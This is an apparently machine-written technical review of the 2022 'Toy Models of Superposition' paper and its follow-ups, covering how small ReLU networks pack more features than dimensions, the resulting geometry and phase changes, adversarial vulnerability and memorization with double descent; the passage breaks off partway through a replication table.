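# Toy Models of Superposition (Elhage et al., 2022) and its follow-ups

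## The toy model and the mathematics of shared dimensions

Superposition is a proposed explanation for why individual neurons in a neural network are often hard to interpret. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and each number is the activation of one neuron. Researchers who study trained networks would like every neuron to stand for one recognizable property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head in a picture. Some neurons do, but others respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, trained very small networks on artificial data whose properties they knew in advance. They showed that such overlap occurs and worked out when.

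### Features as directions

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with one meaning monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

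*Toy Models of Superposition* treats the feature, rather than the neuron, as the basic unit. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and the hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Feature i has a vector W_i, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … A monosemantic neuron is the special case of a feature whose direction runs along one axis. What counts as a feature in a real network is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular. The toy models avoid this problem because each feature is a known entry of a synthetic input.

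A space of m dimensions can contain only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can contain grows exponentially with m. Superposition means using these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, because an active feature produces a false signal on any other feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

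Anthropic was interested in safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about what the model will not do, even for dangers nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues had in mind subtle claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. They did not expect to find a model with no deception features at all, since a model that represents the world will also represent its unpleasant parts. A list of the neurons would be a list of the features only if there were no superposition and the features lined up with neurons.

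The idea predates the paper. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which assign each word a vector. They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the physical act), with larger weights for more common senses. Using sparse coding, a method that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few vectors from a larger learned set, they found about 2,000 "discourse atoms" that correspond roughly to topics. Olah and colleagues used the word "superposition" for circuits that spread a feature across many neurons, presumably to fit more features in. Mathematicians had meanwhile developed compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long vector from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero. The field still lacked a network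 in which researchers could check the hypothesis against known features.

### The ReLU output model

The test is to squeeze a long list of features through a narrow layer and see how many come back. The input x has n entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. A matrix W compresses x into a hidden vector with only m entries, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

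h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction W_i. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, and b is a learned offset, or bias, for each output. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

In the n-by-n matrix WᵀW, the diagonal entries ‖W_i‖² measure how strongly each feature is recovered, and the off-diagonal entries W_i·W_j measure the interference between pairs of features.

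Because the model depends on W only through WᵀW, rotating its hidden space doesn't change its behavior. For any rotation O, replacing W with OW gives (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one even though its hidden coordinates have changed. Nothing distinguishes the coordinate axes from any other set of perpendicular directions, so a single hidden coordinate, or "neuron", has no meaning of its own. Such a layer has no privileged basis. The same is true of word embeddings and, in theory, of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In a transformer's feed-forward (MLP) layers, however, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the computation. This gives features a reason to line up with the axes, though they may still not do so.

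Rotation also shows that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features lie along two neuron axes. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Superposition means that feature directions overlap but the features can still be read back.

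### Why a linear model stops at m features

Without the ReLU, the toy model shows no superposition. With 20 features of declining importance and five dimensions, the linear model x′ = WᵀWx + b keeps only the five most important features, however sparse the features are. This is close to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that account for most of the variation.

To explain why, Elhage and colleagues adapt a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, which gives a loss of the form

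L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

The left-hand sum is the feature benefit, which shrinks as the model reconstructs features closer to full strength. The right-hand sum is the interference. Suppose two features share one dimension and have importances 1 and I, where I is below 1. If the model stores feature 1 perfectly and then adds a little of feature 2, with squared weight s, the benefit term falls at a rate of 2I per unit of s, while interference rises at a rate of 1 + I, which is larger. At equal importance, sharing at best breaks even. Storing the features in opposite directions doesn't help, because the interference term squares their overlap and so discards its sign. Greater sparsity doesn't help either, because it scales both terms down by the same factor.

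### What the ReLU changes

For the ReLU model, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once:

L = pⁿL_n + … + pSⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

Here L_k collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. When features are rare, the last two terms dominate. With 20 features at a density of 0.01, for example, about 82% of inputs are empty, 17% contain one feature, and under 2% contain two or more. The empty-input term L₀ only penalizes positive biases, so L₁ largely decides which arrangement is best:

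L₁ = Σ_i ∫₀¹ I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖²x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)² dx_i

As in the linear case, there is a benefit term and an interference term, but the overlap W_j·W_i is now inside a ReLU. If the overlap is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU outputs zero, which is correct for an inactive feature. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference. For example, a bias of −0.1 removes any false signal of 0.1 or less, but it also lowers the output for each active feature by 0.1. Longer feature vectors can partly offset this reduction.

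If we further assume that all represented features have equal importance and unit length, and that the biases are zero, then minimizing L₁ amounts to spreading points apart on a sphere. This resembles the Thomson problem of placing mutually repelling charges on a sphere, and it is why regular polygons and polyhedra appear in trained models.

Interference still causes error when two features are active together, because negative overlap then subtracts from a signal that should be there. Whether superposition lowers the loss overall depends on how often this happens, and the smallest possible case shows the tradeoff exactly.

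### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the model has one hidden dimension, zero bias and two features, each with density p, whose importances are 1 and I. It can store only feature 1 (W = [1, 0]), store only feature 2 (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]), which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. They give closed-form losses for these options in a separate notebook; the arithmetic that follows comes directly from the definition of the loss.

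The model always reconstructs an ignored feature as zero, so the feature's expected squared error is the mean of x². The feature is active with probability p, and when it is active its value is uniform on [0, 1], which gives a mean square of 1/3. Ignoring feature 1 therefore adds p/3 to the expected loss, and ignoring feature 2 adds Ip/3.

For the antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, say with values 0.7 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the pair's expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

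So ignoring a feature has a cost proportional to p, and sharing has a cost proportional to p². For rare enough features, sharing must win. The pair beats ignoring feature 2 when p is below 2I/(1 + I), which for I = 0.1 is 2/11, or about 0.18. Values on either side of the threshold bear this out:

| Arrangement (I = 0.1) | Cost at p = 0.1 | Cost at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore feature 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
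| Ignore feature 1 | 0.0333 | 0.1667 |
| Antipodal pair | 0.0018 | 0.0458 |

As p rises past 2/11, the best weight for feature 2 among these options jumps from −1 to 0, and the slope of the lowest achievable loss halves, from 1/15 to 1/30. Physicists call this kind of abrupt switch a first-order phase change.

Recovering both features in the pair well requires the ReLU. Shi and colleagues analyze the same arrangement with features that are either on or off. As the features become rarer, the share of each feature's variance that the ReLU readout recovers approaches 100%, while the best linear readout stays at 50%. A researcher who probed this hidden layer with a linear tool could conclude that rare features were half missing, even though the ReLU readout recovers them almost perfectly.

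### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues checked the theory by training models while varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The resulting map has the same three regions as the theoretical map, in which the second feature is absent, shares the dimension, or has it to itself. In the arithmetic above, the pair has the lowest loss of the three options at p = 0.5 only when I lies between 1/3 and 3, while at p = 0.1 it has the lowest loss across the whole range they tested.

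Toy Models of Superposition repeats the exercise with three features in two dimensions. The extra feature can form an antipodal pair with one of the others, or the other two can form the pair and leave the extra feature a dimension of its own. Sharp boundaries appeared again. However, the theoretical version compared only four arrangements and left out the one in which all three features share the plane as a triangle. With directions 120 degrees apart, every overlap is negative, so the triangle returns any single active feature perfectly. But three equally strong features cancel to zero, so that input can't be distinguished from an empty one.

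The theoretical maps compare hand-picked candidates, which may not include the true optimum. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. He found another phase, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and each output is the average of the two inputs. This "confused feature" regime, as McGrath called it, occurs when features are dense and both matter. At equal importance, each output is wrong by half the difference between the inputs, and the total loss is p/3 − p²/4. This is lower than the antipodal pair's p²/3 when p exceeds 4/7.

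This phase arises partly because the model has no bias. A model with a bias could store one feature and always output the mean, p/2, for the other, which at equal importance also gives a loss of exactly p/3 − p²/4. More generally, McGrath found that some transitions are smooth, with the best weights changing gradually from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurred patch where the three regions of the trained map meet. In other places the loss has two separate minima, so training can settle in the worse one. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the maps and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) later derived a closed formula for the theoretical loss and used it to show that with two hidden dimensions regular polygons are critical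 points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

### How many features fit

A result from compressed sensing limits how far larger models can compress their inputs. Recovering every vector with n entries, at most k of them nonzero, requires at least on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. Elhage and colleagues prove that the same bound applies to the number of hidden dimensions in the toy model if the model reconstructs every such vector to within a small error and the compression roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Their proof turns the model into a compressed-sensing algorithm by keeping the k largest outputs and solving for their exact values, then applies a known lower bound for such algorithms.

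In the toy model, about pn features are active at a time, so the requirement becomes m of order np log(1/p). At a fixed density p, the number of features that fit grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. More features fit per dimension when each is active less often. Ignoring a constant that the theory does not fix, the formula allows about 4 features per dimension at a density of 0.1, 22 at 0.01 and 145 at 0.001.

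The theorem does not strictly cover trained toy models, because they minimize average error and may fail badly on particular inputs, as the antipodal pair does when both features are active. But the same scaling appears in training. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model on equally important features, typically 10,000 of them with about 50 active at once, and varied the width. In narrow models, the features split into a group with substantial vectors and a group with almost none, even though all the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, every feature had a vector. This width grows as k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. The explanation extends the two-feature comparison between the error from dropping a feature and the error from the interference it causes if kept. As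 the model widens, the share of features represented rises continuously to 100%, unlike the jump in the two-feature case.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (June 2026), Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study how much superposition can improve reconstruction. Their model is nearly the same, with equal importances, but it has no bias, its feature values are symmetric around zero, and an odd power such as the cube replaces the ReLU. Cubing suppresses interference of either sign, since it shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001. They measure the gain, the reduction in expected squared error compared with always outputting zero. Without overlapping directions, the best possible gain is of order pm, and a linear model can do no better even with overlap.

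Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that, with superposition and a power q, the best gain is of order pm^q, provided that the features are rare enough (p below about 1/m^q) and numerous enough (n above m^q). With a cube (q = 3) and ten dimensions, the gain is equivalent to representing about 1,000 features, compared with ten without superposition, constants aside. For a broad class of bell-shaped feature distributions, the gain never exceeds order m at any density. Between the very sparse regime and that ceiling, their upper and lower bounds do not meet, and simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions did not settle which is closer to the true gain. The proof of the lower bound uses an intricate set of directions built from finite-field algebra. They doubt that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, finds anything so structured, and they list what kind of solutions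 it does reach as an open problem.

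## What small networks learn from unlimited data

The two-feature calculation only ranks arrangements chosen in advance. To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained a larger model with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, in which each feature is 30% less important than the one before (I_i = 0.7^i). A program generates the inputs, so the training data is effectively unlimited.

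When every feature is always active, the ReLU model behaves like the linear one. It stores the five most important features along perpendicular directions and outputs the average value for each of the other 15. As features become rarer, the model represents more of them. The less important features start sharing dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones keep dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, every feature shares dimensions with others. Some overlaps are then positive, and the biases become negative to remove the resulting false signals. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in essentially the same way.

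A model with two dimensions and five features stores more of them as the features become sparser. When the features are dense, it stores two and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four as two antipodal pairs and leaves out the least important one. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues then made all features equally important and equally sparse, with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They estimated how many features a model represented by adding up its squared weights, since a represented feature contributes about 1 to this sum and an ignored feature about 0. Dividing 30 by the sum gives the number of dimensions per feature. As sparsity rose, this number tended to stick at 1 and at 1/2 rather than falling steadily, and it stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At 1/2, the 30 dimensions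 hold 60 features in antipodal pairs.

To look at features one by one, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including feature i itself, extends along the same direction. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so D = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each vector has two neighbors at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees. Their squared overlaps are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, and D = 2/5.

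In the trained models, dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponded to a shape:

| Shape | Features (p) | Dimensions (d) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of arranging repelling charges on a sphere. For example, eight charges settle into a square antiprism rather than the more familiar cube.

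Other Thomson solutions appeared only as separate, smaller shapes. Five charges form a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found three features with D = 2/3 and two with D = 1/2, whereas five features sharing three dimensions equally would each have D = 3/5. The axis through the poles is perpendicular to the plane of the triangle, so the bipyramid splits into a triangle and an antipodal pair that do not interfere with each other. The seven-charge solution splits into a pentagon and a pair for the same reason. This may explain why a 30-dimensional model contains shapes that need at most three dimensions. Splitting the space into small perpendicular parts also limits how many features can interfere at once.

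Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, derive the fractions from the theory of tight frames. A tight frame is a set of vectors that covers every direction of its space equally. For p unit vectors w_j in d dimensions, this means that Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ = (p/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. The denominator of D_i then becomes

Σ_j (w_i·w_j)² = w_iᵀ (p/d) I w_i = p/d

so D_i = d/p, which gives every fraction in the table.

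There is also a reason to expect tight frames. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues call the same quantity "capacity" and prove that its total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. If the total reaches this limit, the features must divide into mutually perpendicular groups, each forming a tight frame. Ivanov and colleagues prove a similar result by a different method and add evidence that trained models come close to the limit. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the total approximately equaled the number of dimensions, falling slightly short when features were very sparse.

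This account does not fully determine the shapes. A cube and a square antiprism both give D = 3/8. Seven vectors in three dimensions can form a single tight frame with D = 3/7, but the toy model splits them into groups of five and two. Scherlis and colleagues also trained a different toy model, which computes a weighted sum of squared features instead of reconstructing its input. In that model, all the features that shared dimensions ended up in one large group. The limit on total capacity allows both outcomes, so the task and the loss must determine which one occurs.

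Features reach these fractions abruptly during training. In one run that ended with every feature in an antipodal pair, individual features jumped between dimensionalities, and the loss dropped at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such jumps, each too small to see.

### Unequal and correlated features

Real features differ in frequency. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon of five features, each with density 0.05, and varied the density of one. When that feature became more common, the others moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution became two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out. The pentagon deforms smoothly before this point, but the switch is abrupt because the loss curves of the two arrangements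 cross there. Gradient descent often stopped at the worse arrangement, so they had to train each model several times and keep the best result.

Real features also occur together, as fur, ears and eyes tend to in pictures of animals. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with correlated sets, in which either all the features are active or none are. They also created anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time.

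When two equally important features share one dimension as an antipodal pair, errors occur only when both are active. If the features never occur together, the expected loss is zero. If they always occur together, it is p/3, the same as for ignoring one feature. In that case, storing their sum and outputting the average for both is better, with an expected loss of p/12.

The trained models fit this pattern. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the features within each pair lay at right angles, where they do not interfere. With two anticorrelated pairs, the features within each pair pointed in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the models arranged the six features as a hexagon with partners side by side, so that interference within each pair was positive. Right angles within every pair would have left some features from different pairs less than 60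 degrees apart.

The six features in the three pairs kept separate directions below a density of about 0.05. As the features became more common, one pair after another collapsed into its first principal component, (a + b)/√2 for features a and b, and all three pairs had collapsed by a density of about 0.25. The model then stored the combined strength of each pair but no longer represented its two features separately.

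A larger model represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between sets. A researcher who studied only inputs from one set could therefore use methods that assume no superposition. Elhage and colleagues caution that this would not be enough for safety, which requires claims about the full range of inputs.

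*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) gives correlation a larger role, showing that interference between correlated features can improve reconstruction. If two features usually occur together, what one adds to the other's output is often correct. In the paper's experiments, some of which used internet text, models arranged features by how often they occurred together. This produced clusters of related features and circular arrangements like those researchers have found in language models. These arrangements were especially common when the hidden layer was narrow and training penalized large weights. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a full mathematical account of when this helpful interference matters more than the ReLU's filtering.

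Correlations also make independently trained models more alike. Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained ten models under each of several conditions and compared the angles between class directions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average correlation between models was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.80 for globally correlated inputs. Elhage and colleagues had considered detecting polysemantic neurons by comparing models, which would work if each model combined features at random. The method would fail where correlations lead different models to the same combinations.

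### Neurons that share work

None of these models has neurons in a meaningful sense, because rotating the hidden layer leaves their behavior unchanged. Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden coordinates a role by adding a second ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of W now connects a feature to a particular neuron, and training aligns features with neurons in patterns that depend on feature density. The researchers used ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 models at each density and examined the best. At densities above about 0.5, every neuron represented one feature. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons, while the next three shared the remaining two. One of those three activated both neurons, and the others activated one each. Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons therefore coexisted in the same layer, as they do in real networks.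 Below a density of about 0.04, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons, which is enough for every feature to have its own pair.

This model is flawed because copying an input does not require a hidden ReLU. The ReLU only restricts how the model can store information, and the model learns to avoid this restriction. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. If there are no biases but many features, the model approximates a bias by averaging over the features.

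Elhage and colleagues chose a task that needs the ReLU. Feature values range from −1 to 1, and the network must output the absolute value of each. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a dedicated circuit uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. A model with three features and six neurons learned this circuit. Its input and output weights are separate matrices, so the weight from a feature to a neuron can differ from the weight from that neuron to the output.

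The network had 100 features, with importances of 0.8^i, and 40 neurons, enough for dedicated circuits for only 20 features. At feature densities of 0.3 and above, every neuron was monosemantic. At 0.03, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled features of low importance, and at 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. So the network was computing a nonlinear function of features that shared neurons, as well as storing them.

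Many of these neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature, while weaker activations came from several. A researcher who examined only the strongest activations would wrongly conclude that such a neuron was monosemantic. Earlier work on language models had found neurons with the same pattern.

In one trained model, Elhage and colleagues traced how two features shared a neuron, through what they call asymmetric superposition. The neuron has input weights [2, −1/2], so its activation is

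a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

Its output weights are [1/2, 2], so it adds a/2 to the first output and 2a to the second. If x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0, then a = 0.8, and the first output correctly receives 0.4, but the second receives a false signal of 1.6. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.4, then a = 0.2, and the second output correctly receives 0.4, while the first receives a false signal of only 0.1. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, both false signals would be 0.4.

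The unequal weights concentrate the interference on the second output, where another neuron can counteract it. When x₁ is positive, that neuron inhibits the second output strongly enough to make the total negative, and the final ReLU turns it into zero. This is correct as long as feature 2 is inactive. When both features are active, the inhibition can suppress feature 2's signal, but this is rare if the features are sparse.

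Training does not always produce shared computation. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that their network achieved a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the architecture had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the unmixed task. It handled half of the features and dropped the others when trained with squared error, but spread each feature over five to seven neurons when trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The absolute-value result shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but small changes to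 the task or the loss can remove it. Researchers disagree about whether the MLP layers of real language models compute this way.

### Attacks and interference weights

Superposition can make a network easier to attack, because interference lets an attacker shift one output by slightly changing many other features at once. Elhage and colleagues tested attacks up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training against attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input. In the synthetic experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed once every class had its own dimension. Superposition is therefore enough to cause this weakness in small models, but adversarial examples in real networks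 may have other causes, and Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes.

Interference also makes weights harder to interpret. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats WᵀW as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. The diagonal entries do this copying, and the rest are largely interference, a by-product of compression. In two models trained from different random starting points, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds.

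Interference is a serious obstacle to explaining a model's behavior across all inputs. Such an explanation has to account for the weights between all pairs of features, and many of those weights may reflect only interference. Anthropic's attribution graphs largely avoid the problem because each one explains the response to a single input. Removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss would identify the useful ones, but this is impractical for models with millions of features. Rules that need less computation, such as keeping weights with large average effects, looked promising in the toy model. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe all of these results as preliminary.

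### Replications and doubts about the geometry

Researchers at three other organizations replicated parts of the 2022 paper with their own code. Sachan of Redwood and McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the basic experiments and the phase diagrams, and Sachan also reproduced the plot of equal features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clusters of dimensionality and the jumps during training. Errors in Anthropic's code are therefore unlikely to explain the main findings.

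The replications do not show that other networks would behave the same way. Sachan commented that the phase diagram depends on the activation function, which led Scherlis and colleagues to make a fuller comparison. They tested Anthropic's model and their own Redwood model with a ReLU, a quadratic function and GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. In Anthropic's model, features stayed near half a dimension over a large part of the diagram, presumably because they formed antipodal pairs. In Redwood's model, the region where features shared dimensions was narrower, and a feature's capacity changed more smoothly from 0 to 1. Redwood's diagram had the same general shape for all three functions.

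Redwood's quadratic model also has an exact threshold for when features share dimensions. They share only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally large. For a feature with density p that is uniform over a symmetric range when active, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing requires a density below 0.6. Even below that density, very important features get a full dimension, and very unimportant ones get none.

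If features form many small groups, as in Anthropic's model, a suitable rotation of the hidden layer leaves each neuron representing only a few features. No rotation can do this if the features form one large group, as in Redwood's model.

Even in Anthropic's model, the regular shapes do not appear at every sparsity. Olah, Turner and Conerly found pentagons at a density of 0.25 but no clean geometry at 0.001, although interference between features still appeared to have an upper limit. In the original paper, Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. They were much less certain about the geometry and the training dynamics, and wrote that the shapes seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true".

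## What the same networks do with limited data

The networks described so far trained on effectively unlimited data, so they had no fixed set of examples to memorize. Real networks train on finite data and memorize some of it. A language model, for example, can recite long passages word for word. The simplest mechanism would be a lookup table, in which one neuron detects each memorized passage and triggers its continuation, but this would use up neurons very quickly. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) suggested that networks could store the detectors in superposition instead. A text can match only one memorized passage at a time, so the detectors would never be active together and would not interfere.

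Henighan and colleagues tested the idea on the ReLU output model, which compresses an input into m hidden dimensions and reconstructs it. Each input had 10,000 equally important features, and each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so an average of ten were active. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, they scaled every input to length 1 and trained each network on a fixed set of T examples. Most of the networks had only two hidden dimensions, which made the results easy to plot. Training took 50,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer, using all T examples at every step and a mild weight decay that steadily shrank the weights. They chose the task to make the effect as strong as possible, and they had to tune the training carefully to produce it.

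### From training examples to features

When T is small, the feature directions (the columns of W) look randomly scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples, h_i = WX_i, form a regular polygon with T corners. The network represents each training example as if it were a feature. Henighan and colleagues call these "data point features", in contrast to the "generalizing features" that produced the data.

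They also measured the dimensionality of each training example by replacing the feature directions W_i with the hidden vectors h_i in the formula for feature dimensionality. When the hidden vectors form a regular polygon of radius r, the numerator is r² and the denominator is r²T/2, so every example has dimensionality 2/T. The trained networks matched this value when T was small.

With about 5,000 or more examples, the networks learned features instead. Each network arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The five had dimensionalities somewhat below the usual 2/5, probably because the many ignored features still had small weights, which together increased the denominator in the dimensionality formula. With only two dimensions, the networks could generalize very little. Five features account for 5/10,000 of an average input's squared length, so learning them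 perfectly would remove only 0.05% of the error on new inputs.

### Why a polygon can memorize

Suppose that the T examples have length 1, contain no negative entries and share no active features. The product X_j·X_k is then 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Space the hidden vectors h_k evenly around a circle of radius r, and let W = Σ_k h_k X_kᵀ, so that WX_k = h_k. Finally, scale the bias to each example's entries by setting b = β Σ_j X_j. For the input X_k, the network computes

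x′ = ReLU(Σ_j (h_j·h_k + β) X_j)

Because the examples do not overlap, the ReLU acts on each one separately. Example X_j appears in the output with strength ReLU(r² cos θ + β), where θ is the angle between h_j and h_k. To reproduce X_k exactly, this strength must be 1 for X_k and 0 for every other example. The two neighbors on the circle are the hardest to remove because they have the largest overlap with h_k. The smallest radius that works therefore satisfies

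r² + β = 1

r² cos(2π/T) + β = 0

which gives

r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T))

β = −cos(2π/T)/(1 − cos(2π/T))

For T = 6, r² is 2 and β is −1. The correct example gets 2 − 1 = 1, and its two neighbors, 60 degrees away, get 1 − 1 = 0. The other three get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. For T = 30, r² is about 45.8 and β is about −44.8.

With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions could hold any number of such examples. But the radius grows roughly in proportion to T, so memorizing more examples requires larger weights and makes the memories more fragile. With 30 examples, the output of 1 is the difference between 45.8 and 44.8, so shrinking the hidden vector by just over 2% reduces the output to zero. With six examples, the vector has to shrink by 50%.

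The hidden vectors were longest at around T = 30, and the overall sizes of W and b followed the same trend. All three fell sharply once T reached the intermediate range, so networks with larger polygons probably reproduced their examples only approximately. Training occasionally failed on small datasets, apparently leaving the examples on two circles of different sizes.

### Double descent

For intermediate values of T, neither the features nor the examples form a clean shape, and the test error (the error on new inputs) rises before it falls. This is a form of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as data or model size grows. It contradicts the usual expectation that more data reduces overfitting. Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random datasets at each size, and the rise appeared in the average. The rise was small, with a test loss of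 about 1.01 in the intermediate range, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero on these inputs.

Researchers often study double descent by adding label noise, meaning wrong answers in the training data. There is no label noise here, because the target is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the double descent to compression. Two dimensions cannot hold 10,000 features without some reconstruction error, and this error acts as noise.

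To check that the effect did not depend on having only two hidden dimensions, they varied the dataset size T and the hidden-layer size m together, averaging four networks at each combination. In some regions, adding data raised the test loss, and in others, enlarging the hidden layer did. In networks with four hidden dimensions, weaker weight decay and longer training both enlarged this rise. Increasing the weight decay a hundredfold, to 1.0, removed it. Earlier research on double descent had found the same dependence.

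### Replications and the threshold for learning features

Henighan and colleagues published comments from outside researchers alongside their paper. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment and found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes and with a far higher test loss:

| | Original | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate regime begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
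| Features appear | T = 5,000 | T = 20,000 |
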